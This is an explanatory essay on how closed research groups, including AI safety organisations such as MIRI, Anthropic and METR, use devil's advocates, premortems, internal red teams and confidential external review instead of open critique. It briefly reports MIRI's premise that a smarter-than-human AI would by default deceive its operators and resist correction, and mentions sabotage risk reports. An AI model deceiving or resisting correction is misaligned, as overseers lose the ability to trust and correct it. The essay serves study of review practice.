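# Confidential red-teaming and external review of research agendas inside closed groups

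## Closed research groups and what they use in place of open critique

A closed research group keeps most of its work and internal arguments private. Government weapons laboratories are the familiar example. More recently, some organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI have chosen to work this way, and several companies that build the most capable AI models have become more guarded about what they publish.

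Researchers who publish can expect, at least in principle, that strangers will look for their mistakes. A closed group loses that criticism and has to organise its own. It usually appoints a devil's advocate, holds a premortem, keeps an internal red team, shows the work to outsiders who sign a nondisclosure agreement, or combines these methods. Their value depends largely on whether assigned criticism has the same effect as sincere disagreement, and on whether a critic chosen by the group can stay independent of it.

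Four organisations matter most on the AI side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI. In the mid-to-late 2010s it did this mainly through research in mathematics and computer science, but in January 2024 it announced that it now put policy and communications first. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the GPT models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an outside evaluator that tests AI models and reviews companies' arguments about how dangerous those models are.

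### What a research agenda is, and why a group might hide one

A research agenda is a group's stated choice of problems and methods, together with its reasons for thinking that solutions would matter. MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, is a good example. It starts from the claim that a smarter-than-human system would, by default, have incentives to deceive its operators and resist correction. Three questions follow: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its designers improve it, given that the first version will contain mistakes. A reader who rejects the opening claim, or who expects AI to arrive by a route that makes these questions irrelevant, has an objection to the whole programme even if every theorem in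 it is correct.

Groups hide such work for reasons of misuse, competition and security, and the reasons often come mixed.

MIRI's own case for secrecy was mostly about misuse, in a broad sense. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that an insight into making AI safe might also help people make AI more powerful, and that nobody can tell in advance which insights will. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of work that would be harmless to publish, because it puts guaranteed bounds on a computer's rounding errors and speeds nothing up. His other example was probability theory, which cannot by itself classify a cat picture but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

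Soares also gave a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers flinched away from ideas whose implications they had not yet vetted, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. This makes it harder to reintroduce criticism, because the sense of an audience was part of what those researchers were glad to lose.

The same post lists the policy's expected drawbacks, including less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere. Soares planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, was not very worried about the lost benefit to other researchers, and expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks in full, including the lost feedback.

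Competition is the more ordinary motive. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google's AI laboratory had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. It became harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products, the kind of work a critic would most like to see. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that public AI research fell broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind, although the motive cannot be inferred from paper counts. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies in general withholding research they might once have shared.

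Publishing details of how a company monitors its models or guards its computers would help attackers get past those defences. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many such details are legitimately confidential, but they also say outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how that has gone in other industries. If both points hold, neither publishing everything nor trusting the company is a good answer, which leaves some kind of private review.

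Outsiders can seldom tell which motive led a group to withhold something. When Anthropic cut passages from a safety report in 2025, it cited both misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR's reviewers had read the full text and judged the cuts reasonable in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but readers without that access could not check their judgment.

### What open critique supplies

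In open critique, anyone who reads the published work can criticise it, and the authors neither choose nor control these critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the case for it to John Stuart Mill, who argued that because people are fallible, even their true beliefs can be justified only through unobstructed discussion. Karl Popper later made scientists' efforts to expose faults in one another's theories central to scientific method.

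The philosopher Helen Longino's version applies most directly to closed groups. She argues that data support a hypothesis only in light of background assumptions, and that anyone who keeps asking for justification eventually reaches assumptions for which there is no evidence. In her view, the only check on these is critical exchange, within a scientific community or between communities. People who share an assumption have trouble noticing it. According to Soares, MIRI had long required new hires to match its research taste very closely, and in 2018 it still wanted a fairly close match.

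Open critique supplies at least five things that a closed group goes without:

1. Many critics. Readers with different training look for different faults, and the one who knows the relevant counterexample may work in a field the authors have never heard of.
2. Critics nobody selected. The authors cannot leave out the person most likely to object.
3. Reputational stakes. A critic who finds a real error gains standing, and one who is wrong in public loses some. The same goes for the authors.
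4. A public record. Later readers can find the objection next to the claim and see, years on, who was right.
5. Replies that others can judge. Authors may answer a critic, but they do not get to rule on whether the answer was good enough.

Open critique depends on readers having access to the research. The psychologist Simine Vazire, in *Towards a more self-correcting science*, argues for transparent research because it makes errors easier to detect and correct. Access alone is not enough, though. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists Longino's conditions for effective criticism, which plenty of open science fails to meet: established venues, shared public standards, a community that responds to criticism, and intellectual authority spread equally among qualified people.

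The shortfall in open critique can be partly measured. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the 15 top-ranked journals in each of 22 disciplines. Of these 330 journals, 207 (63%) accepted critiques of papers they had published; in mathematics, only 2 of 15 did. Journals often set tight limits, and The Lancet allowed only letters of up to 250 words, submitted within two weeks. In a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018, all in journals that accepted critiques, 39 (1.9%) had received at least one. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques these articles received, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged.

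A group that keeps its research private may therefore give up less than the ideal of open critique suggests, at least for an average paper. The figure probably understates the loss for AI safety, where much of the debate happens on forums and around preprints that a survey of journals would miss. A count of critiques also doesn't measure the care authors take because somebody might check their work.

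### The four substitutes

Dissent is assigned when someone gives people the task of arguing against a plan, whatever they believe, and authentic when people argue against it because they hold the opposing view.

A devil's advocate is a group member whom the others appoint to argue against the favoured option, even if the advocate privately likes it. In dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method, one subgroup builds a counter-plan on opposite assumptions and the whole group debates both plans. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, is doubtful about role-play. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that the other person's real belief makes people rethink more than the information that person offers does. Experiments have found differences between assigned and authentic dissent. Nemeth considers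 one investment firm's practice about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. Staff there who have already decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong, and then face questioning.

In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The technique relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone spends a few minutes individually writing down reasons, and each person in turn reads one out, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Klein wanted to make it safe for people who already had doubts to voice them. In one session, a team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff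 meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. A premortem can therefore draw out authentic dissent where it exists, but only from participants.

An internal red team is a group of staff whose standing job is to find faults in their own organisation's methods or arguments. They have far more time and access than a devil's advocate, and the organisation they criticise pays their salaries. Anthropic has such a team, called Alignment Stress-Testing. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader connected its work to the internal review required by the company's voluntary safety policy.

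Confidential external review is assessment by outsiders who see private material and agree to limits on what they disclose. The organisation usually also has a right of publication review, which lets it check, redact or block the reviewer's text before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Working this closely lets reviewers see more, but it also raises the risk of capture, in which their judgment drifts towards the interests or views of the group under review.

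Set against the five functions of open critique, the substitutes look roughly like this:

| | Devil's advocate | Premortem | Internal red team | Confidential external review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many critics | No, usually one | The whole team, nobody else | A few staff | A few outsiders |
| Critics nobody selected | No | No | No, the employer hires them | Rarely; the group usually chooses or approves them |
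| Reputational stakes | Weak, since everyone knows it is a role | Some credit within the team | Real, but the employer controls the career | Real, if reviewers publish under their own name |
| Public record | No | No | Only if the employer publishes | Partial, subject to publication review |
| Replies others can judge | Colleagues only | Weak; the project manager decides what to change | Colleagues and managers | Partial; readers see the reply but not all the evidence |

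Of the substitutes in the table, external review provides the most of what open critique offers. None of them clearly provides critics whom nobody selected, and it is hard to see how any could, since somebody has to decide who gets access. A group can let a funder or a regulator make that decision, which is better, but somebody is still selecting the critics.

### Agendas, risk arguments, models and single results

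People use "review" and "red-teaming" for several jobs that need different evidence and different reviewers.

A single result is the easiest thing to check in private. A reviewer with the proof, code or data can often tell whether it holds, and a second reviewer will usually agree. The question remains clear even when secrecy limits how many people can examine the result.

Giving a model tasks and measuring what it does can produce precise findings that still leave out most of what matters about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from tests of one component. They argue that risk also depends on computing hardware and on how the company governs itself, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

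A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its AI models pose. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In its 2025 review, METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR (2026) later examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. Reviewers can also write their own assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on terms that gave METR more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had.

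Reviewing a research agenda means asking whether the work is worth doing and whether it could succeed. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed MIRI's agenda in 2016, it asked separately how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Judgements of relevance depend on forecasts about how AI will develop, which no test available at the time of review can settle. Competent, careful reviewers can still disagree completely, and they can approve every result yet think the agenda a waste of effort. Closed groups most need people with different assumptions for this kind of review, which model tests and risk reports cover least.

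### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect. An experimenter gives the same problem to several groups, assigns a devil's advocate to some of them, and compares the decisions. But the participants are often students who have just met and whose careers don't depend on the outcome. The problem also usually has a known best answer, which a research agenda lacks.

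Field studies follow real teams with real stakes, but they don't assign dissent at random. A team may argue a lot because its project is going badly, and a simple correlation would make the arguing look like the cause of the project's problems. Studies of financial auditors and other reviewers who depend on the people they review can measure capture across many cases. Their findings apply to AI safety only by analogy, and the analogy is better for reviewing a company's risk report than for judging whether a line of mathematics is worth pursuing.

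Historians often know how secret government research turned out, which is its one advantage over more recent cases. But people remember the dramatic episodes. A handful of these can show that honest review under secrecy is possible, or how it breaks down, but not how often either happens.

The record of AI safety organisations is the most relevant and probably the thinnest. The reviewed groups and their reviewers wrote much of it themselves, under confidentiality terms, and for the gravest risks there is no outcome yet to check anyone's judgment against. Some of the rest comes from leaks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Such reporting is good evidence that dissent exists around these companies, but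 much weaker evidence about whether their internal reviewers had already heard the same objections and what they did about them.

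## What theory says about appointed, sincere and hand-picked critics

The more likely a critic was to object anyway, the less the objection should worry a group. An objection from someone who objects to everything gives no warning. Much of the theory about critics builds on this idea. The rest concerns how hard a critic looks for faults and whether anyone else can check the findings.

### A worked example

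Suppose a closed group thinks there is a 50% chance that its research agenda has a fatal flaw, such as a false assumption about how AI will develop. A critic reads the agenda and either objects to it or endorses it. The group can then update its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Because the starting odds are even, the new probability of a flaw is the chance of this verdict if the agenda is flawed, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of the same verdict if the agenda is sound.

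All the rates in this example are made up for illustration. A sincere critic of fair ability objects to 80% of flawed agendas and 20% of sound ones, so an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.8, and an endorsement lowers it to 0.2. An appointed advocate must always object, so the objection itself leaves the probability at 0.5, and only the content of the arguments can change it. A friendly reviewer, who would like the agenda to succeed, objects to 30% of flawed agendas and 5% of sound ones. The table adds a hostile reviewer with the opposite leaning.

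| Critic | Objects if flawed | Objects if sound | Probability of a flaw after an objection | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Appointed advocate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Never endorses |
| Friendly | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Hostile | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

### Why Mill wanted opponents who mean it

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that people who never hear an accepted opinion contested end up unable to defend it, even if it is true, and eventually keep the phrases while losing the meaning. In his view, hearing the objections from their own teachers doesn't help much, because the teachers present them in their own way and attach refutations. People need to hear objections from those "who defend them in earnest".

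Mill's reason is that someone who believes an argument is more likely to know its most persuasive version, and that a listener who has never felt the force of that version doesn't really know why the accepted opinion survives it. The worked example gives a different reason: a sincere objection is itself evidence, since the critic could have endorsed the agenda and didn't. Relatedly, the philosopher Neil Levy (2023) holds that authors' attitudes to their own arguments can properly affect how readers receive them.

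An appointed advocate with enough skill and time might reconstruct the best version of an objection, which would give Mill most of what he wanted, though the advocate's willingness to argue it would still prove nothing. When an important truth has no real opponents, Mill thought people had to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. But a closed AI group usually has plenty of real opponents outside the group, so his argument favours bringing one in over asking a colleague to play the part. Psychologists have since tested in the laboratory whether listeners think harder when the dissenter is sincere.

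Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side and a student could learn the grounds of a theorem just by following the proof. Much of MIRI's early research was mathematical, but the exception covers at most its theorems. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether theorems about idealised agents will matter for the AI systems that people actually build, and Mill thought that defending a view on such a question consists mostly of answering the case for rival views.

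Mill also described something close to a closed group. By his account, the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. Mill granted that the clergy learned their opponents' case this way, but he thought it made them clever advocates and did little for their freedom of mind. His deeper complaint was that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory if the objector never gets the chance to show that it isn't. A single round of comments, answered in private after the reviewer has left, doesn't give the reviewer that chance. A group can provide it and still keep the work confidential by showing the reviewer its reply and letting the reviewer respond.

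Mill's chapter also offers some support for closed groups. He worried about promising thinkers who dare not follow an argument through because it might lead to heresy, which is close to Soares's psychological reason for secrecy at MIRI. Privacy may well help people come up with strange ideas, even if it makes those ideas harder to test. But closed groups can have heresies of their own, and a small staff who all know one another may find those harder to voice than any idea an outside audience would object to.

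### Critics who share the group's assumptions

Sincerity doesn't help if the critic and the group make the same mistake. Suppose three sincere critics all endorse the agenda. If they reached their verdicts independently, the probability of a flaw drops from 0.5 to about 0.015. If they all rely on one shared assumption, so that they always give the same verdict, the probability drops only to 0.2, the same as after one endorsement. A group that hires people for their matching research taste, as MIRI did, is probably closer to the second case.

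This is one way to quantify Longino's concern about background assumptions. Critical discussion is supposed to catch bad assumptions, but in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) she adds that some forms of discussion merely spread one person's outlook to everyone else. Her four conditions for effective criticism are meant to prevent that.

A closed group can meet some of Longino's conditions better than others. One is that a community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism, which a group can manage in private. Staff could check this by comparing the agenda before and after its reviews. Equality of authority is harder to achieve. Longino allows people with relevant training to have more say on some matters, but she rules out a consensus that rests on economic power or on excluding dissenters. The people whose work is in question usually pay the appointed critic's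 salary.

Public standards cause a problem peculiar to research agendas. Longino holds that shared standards oblige a community to answer criticism that bears on its goals and entitle it to ignore criticism that doesn't. But an agenda is partly a choice of goals, so a group could dismiss the objection that it is working on the wrong problem as irrelevant to the problem it has chosen. Longino replies that the standards are themselves open to criticism, by appeal to other goals that the community holds fixed for the moment. For example, someone who thought MIRI's mathematics was irrelevant could appeal to the aim of reducing risk from AI, which MIRI shared. Longino also thinks that people outside the community may do the evaluating, even if they don't accept all its standards.

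Lee and Schunn explain that Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities and their procedures, with journals and conferences as the usual venues. Even a very able reviewer could not supply it alone. A closed group may not need this much, though. If it only wants to find its worst mistake, one well-informed outsider with different assumptions might be enough.

### Paying someone to argue one side

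Mill and Longino largely take it for granted that critics will look for faults, but economists tend not to. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason to hire people to argue one side even when the employer only wants the truth. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out the assumptions: searching for evidence takes effort that the employer can't verify, the employer ties rewards to the decision because decisions are easier to verify than evidence, and nobody can forge or hide what they find.

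Under these conditions a single neutral investigator has a bad incentive. Evidence for a proposal and evidence against it cancel out, which leaves the decision where it would have been if the investigator had found nothing. Say that looking into either side costs one unit of effort and turns up evidence 60% of the time. The employer acts if the evidence all points one way, and otherwise leaves things as they are. An investigator who earns a reward whenever the employer acts, and who looks into one side only, will collect it 60% of the time. Looking into both sides doubles the effort and cuts that chance to 48%, because the investigator now has to find exactly one of the two pieces of evidence. No reward of this kind, however large, makes the second search worthwhile. (When evidence is harder to find, with less than an even chance on each side, a big enough reward does work, but the employer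 overpays.)

The employer can instead split the job between two advocates and reward each only when their own side wins. If both search, each wins 24% of the time, so a reward of about 4.2 units is just enough to offset each advocate's effort, and the employer gets both searches.

There is a case for appointing an advocate, but it rests on the evidence the advocate finds, since an objection alone is still worth nothing. It also depends on how the advocate is rewarded. A colleague who plays devil's advocate for an afternoon gains little by winning and may lose some goodwill, so Dewatripont and Tirole's argument gives no reason to expect that person to search hard.

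People who already care about the outcome need less incentive to investigate. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory that also allows rewards for evidence, concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators. This brings the economics closer to Mill's view, since a critic who thinks an agenda is misguided will look for the flaw without a large bonus.

Beniers and colleagues also argue that when two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may give up because they can no longer win outright. If the advocates take turns, the employer can adjust the second one's reward to what the first one found. A critic who follows a strong case in favour can then earn the reward just by bringing the group back to undecided. Taking turns is slower, or else leaves less time for each search. Still, the lesson for a research group is that a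 devil's advocate shouldn't have to get a proposal rejected to receive credit.

The weakest assumption, at least for closed groups, is that advocates can't hide evidence. A critic rewarded if the agenda fails has no reason to mention a result that supports it, and only the few people who see the work could notice the omission.

### Why a friend's objection can count for more

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision maker may do well to seek biased advice, even when it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and explained that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

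In the worked example, the friendly reviewer's objection raises the probability of a flaw to 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the sincere critic's. This small difference can matter to a group that is reluctant to change course. If the group considers dropping a sound agenda five times as bad as continuing with a flawed one, it should give up the agenda only if the probability of a flaw exceeds five sixths, or about 0.83. Only the friendly reviewer can then change its decision. If the two mistakes are equally bad, either critic can change the decision, and a group that follows the sincere critic goes wrong 20% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the friendly reviewer.

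Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, study a starker version, in which each source reports the truth when it knows it and otherwise reports whatever it prefers. A friendly source therefore objects only when it has found a flaw, so its objection is conclusive. They show that a decision maker who reasons correctly does better with the source that leans towards what the decision maker already believes, unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable. That exception is a large one for a closed group, whose friends aren't always the people who know most about its likely mistakes.

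A policy maker may learn most from an adviser who is poorly suited to persuading others. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) adds to Calvert's model a parliament whose approval the policy maker needs. If the policy maker only wants information, the best adviser has exactly the same leaning and will recommend the project in just those cases where the policy maker would want it. The policy maker would ignore a "no" from a strongly opposed adviser. But to win over a sceptical parliament, the policy maker may need an adviser closer to parliament's own view. A research group with a sceptical funder is in the same position. The friendly reviewer's endorsement lowers the probability of a flaw only to 0.42, so a funder who wants it below 0.3 would need to hear from the sincere critic or the hostile one.

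In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult an aligned adviser who knows less, a more biased one who knows more, or both. The leader sometimes does better to exclude the aligned adviser, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful.

Calvert's argument works for friends who are slow to object but see the same flaws as others, and works poorly for friends who share the group's blind spots. If the friendly reviewer objects to 30% of flawed agendas but also to 20% of sound ones, an objection raises the probability of a flaw only to 0.6. In a small field, where a group's friends often trained with its staff and read the same things, it is reasonable to expect both some reluctance to object and some shared blind spots. The argument also requires listeners to know about the friendship. Outsiders who mistake a friendly reviewer for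 a sincere critic will put the probability of a flaw at 0.2 after an endorsement, when it should be 0.42. Researchers have measured this kind of bias among reviewers in other fields.

### When the group suppresses objections

Now suppose the group publishes the sincere critic's endorsements and suppresses every objection. Outsiders know this, and know that only half of all agendas get a review, but they can't tell which half. They hear nothing about 90% of flawed agendas, because 50% get no review and the critic objects to 80% of the rest. They hear nothing about 60% of sound ones. An outsider who hears nothing should therefore raise the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.6. Anyone in the group who has read a suppressed objection should put that probability at 0.8.

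Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, where a signal may be false, from bias by omission, where a revealing signal may never appear. The appointed advocate's automatic objection is a bias by commission, while suppression is a bias by omission, which is easier to miss because there is no signal to examine.

Robin Hanson's blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* argues that before people see any piece of information, they should expect it to leave their estimate unchanged on average. If a published endorsement counts in an agenda's favour, silence must therefore count against it. Here, where lower estimates are more favourable, a quarter of agendas get a published endorsement (0.2) and three quarters get silence (0.6), for an average of 0.5. If outsiders ignore silence and stay at 0.5, their estimates will average 0.425, which is too favourable, so the group benefits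 from suppressing unfavourable reviews.

Withholding an objection also helps a group more when reviews are rare. If only a tenth of agendas got a review, silence would barely move the probability, to about 0.52. If every agenda got one, silence would count against an agenda as much as an objection. So a group could tell outsiders a good deal by announcing when each review starts and finishes, even if the text stayed private. A delay might still have an innocent explanation, such as a dispute over security details, and the contract determines what a company can stop a reviewer from publishing.

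Groups can also hire several critics and publish only the review they like. With three independent sincere critics, a flawed agenda has a 49% chance of at least one endorsement, and a sound agenda has a 99% chance. If the group publishes a single endorsement, the probability of a flaw is then 0.33, compared with 0.2 if it had asked only one critic, so readers need to know how many critics the group asked.

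### Arguments that others can check

All these calculations treat a review as a vote. But critics also give reasons, and even people who distrust a critic entirely can check some of those reasons. A counterexample disproves a claimed theorem whether it comes from a friend, an enemy or an appointed critic.

An appointed advocate can be more useful than a sincere critic who only gives a verdict. Suppose an agenda has a one-half probability of being flawed, and the advocate can demonstrate the flaw in half of all flawed agendas and never appears to find one in a sound agenda. A successful demonstration raises the probability of a flaw to 1, and a serious search that finds nothing lowers it to a third. These results don't depend on the advocate's private opinion, but the group needs to know that the search was serious.

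Objections to a research agenda are harder to check than objections to a single result. Some concern facts the group can check, such as whether an existing method already solves a problem it considers open. When an objection rests on a forecast, the group has to rely more on the critic's judgment.

Secrecy makes the critic's identity matter more to outsiders than to the group. Staff can read and test an advocate's argument, but outsiders may get only a verdict and a name. They then have to judge how often that person would have reached the same verdict whatever the agenda's merits. An appointed advocate could therefore be very useful to the group and still give outsiders no reason for confidence.

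The example also simplifies by assuming that everyone knows how often each critic objects, when a real reviewer may have assessed only a few agendas. It holds those rates fixed, though a reviewer who hopes for more work might become less willing to object. And it assumes that an agenda has either a fatal flaw or none, while much useful criticism leads a group to repair its agenda and carry on.

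## Experiments comparing an appointed devil's advocate with no critic

An appointed devil's advocate has to object, so the objection itself is not evidence of a flaw, but the arguments behind it might still improve a decision. Management researchers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by giving students a business problem and comparing those who faced organised opposition with those who didn't. The students who faced opposition usually did better. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the opposition itself, and a business problem that takes an afternoon is a poor model of a research agenda.

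### From rival executives to written critiques

Dialectical inquiry began with a real disagreement, at a company whose top executives had split into two camps over how to run it. Richard Mason, a management scholar, published a field study of the company in 1969. Simko's *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (1992) recounts how Mason presented both camps' plans and showed that every figure in the company's operating data could support either one. The executives thought they were arguing about the data, but they actually disagreed about assumptions. After watching the debate, they drew up a new plan. Other researchers tried the method in other organisations without comparing it with anything else, so nobody could say whether an ordinary meeting would have worked as well.

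To run controlled experiments, Richard Cosier, Charles Schwenk and their colleagues replaced the rival camps with written reports. In a 1978 experiment that Simko describes, 108 business undergraduates managed a simulated shop with two products, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some received a plan with a critique of it (devil's advocate), some received a plan with a counterplan (dialectical), and a control group received nothing. In all three simulated markets, students who read the critique made more profit than those who received only the plan. They also made more than the control group in two of the three.

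This is a fairly clean test of whether a critique helps, since the students had no colleagues to argue with and the main difference between the conditions was what they read. But the experimenters supplied the critique, and a colleague whose boss has just told them to object might not write one as good.

A critique also seemed to work better than a counterplan in these reading experiments. In 1980 Schwenk and Cosier had 96 undergraduates predict companies' price/earnings ratios from three financial measures. They suggested that a counterplan leads readers to choose between two plans, while a critique leads them to re-examine the assumptions. Chanin and Shapiro objected that the dialectical (counterplan) condition was only two written proposals, with no critique. Simko adds that the 1978 experiment left out the structured debate, an essential step in Mason's method. Schweiger and Finger (1984)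 found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, which cast further doubt on how earlier experimenters had set up both methods.

By this point assigned opposition had taken the place of the authentic kind. Nemeth, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others only later compared the two directly.

### How the group versions work

In the 1980s David Schweiger, William Sandberg and several co-authors brought back live argument. Their experiments split each group into two subgroups. Devil's advocacy then goes roughly like this:

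1. One subgroup studies the case and prepares a recommendation, along with the assumptions behind it.
2. It presents both to the other subgroup.
3. The other subgroup attacks the assumptions and the recommendation, without having to propose anything better.
4. The first subgroup revises its proposal and presents it again, and the cycle continues until both subgroups can accept the result.

Dialectical inquiry starts the same way, but the second subgroup must build a counterplan on assumptions opposite to the first one's. The subgroups debate until they agree which assumptions to keep, then write a joint recommendation based on those. The usual comparison is a consensus group, whose members discuss the case until they agree, with nobody assigned to oppose.

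*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated this design with groups of four. If such a group is split evenly, two critics face two proposers, and the critics can prepare together. A lone colleague who plays devil's advocate at the end of a meeting has a much harder job, so good results from the group procedure may not apply there.

### Results with students and managers

Schweiger, Sandberg and James Ragan ran the best-known comparison in 1986, with MBA students who analysed a business case. According to Simko, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups, however, were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more fully and were more willing to keep working together.

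Students might be bad at unstructured discussion, so Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers who did strategic planning, and had them use their methods more than once. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry again made better decisions than consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted the decisions less. This time there was no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

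Opposition may help partly because it leads groups to use their members' abilities more fully. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Groups that used either form of opposition did better than their average member, and their recommendations were better than their best member's. Consensus groups showed no significant gain over their average or best member.

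A newer experiment fits this explanation. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave teams a task in which each member holds a different clue and the team needs every clue to find the best option. Teams often fail at such tasks because members don't share what only they know. Devil's advocacy improved the teams' decisions. This is encouraging for a closed group whose staff have noticed problems but kept quiet about them. It doesn't help with a false assumption that all the staff share, because none of them has the information needed to correct it.

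The choice between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry probably matters little. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) compared them in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy groups developed better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to produce a plan. *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) pooled earlier studies and, according to Simko, concluded that neither method was superior.

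Stone and colleagues also sorted people by cognitive complexity, which is roughly how many distinct considerations a person can take into account and combine. Devil's advocacy groups made up of low scorers wrote worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members participated less equally. Every group in the experiment had some form of opposition, so we can't tell whether those people would have done better without a critic.

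### How strong the overall evidence is

Schwenk published a second meta-analysis in 1990, covering the effects of both methods on decision making. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who didn't. Their summary is about individuals, so it fits the early experiments, in which one person read a critique, better than it fits a research team arguing over its own plan.

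These experiments also compare the advocate with a weak alternative. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research as showing that both techniques improve group performance over an expert-based approach without conflict, in which people work from an expert's plan that nobody has challenged. Most research groups already argue informally about what to work on, so appointing an advocate should help them less than it would help people who would otherwise accept the plan as it stood.

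Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's study. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Whether people took part actively or passively also affected the results. Differences in participants and settings may help explain the disagreement, since most of the experiments used students and had no leader in the room, while the field studies involved practising managers who had a stake in the decision. Mason and his successors also didn't test dialectical inquiry against alternatives, so their studies can't show that devil's advocacy would have done worse.

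In one replication, Robertson (2002), *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects*, 72 undergraduates were randomly assigned, in groups of six, to devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or unstructured consensus. The three methods did not differ significantly in decision quality, conflict or commitment to the decision. But there were only 12 groups, or about four per method. A comparison of four groups with four others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a fairly large one.

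Small samples also weaken the positive findings. Chanin and Simko had four student groups and two groups of managers per condition. With only two groups per condition, chance can easily produce a big difference, and journals are more likely to publish a big difference than a null result.

### How experimenters scored quality

A business case has no official correct answer, so in the 1986 experiment people who taught and researched management rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. This is a sensible way to compare groups that have all read the same case, but nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings measure only how good each plan looked to experts.

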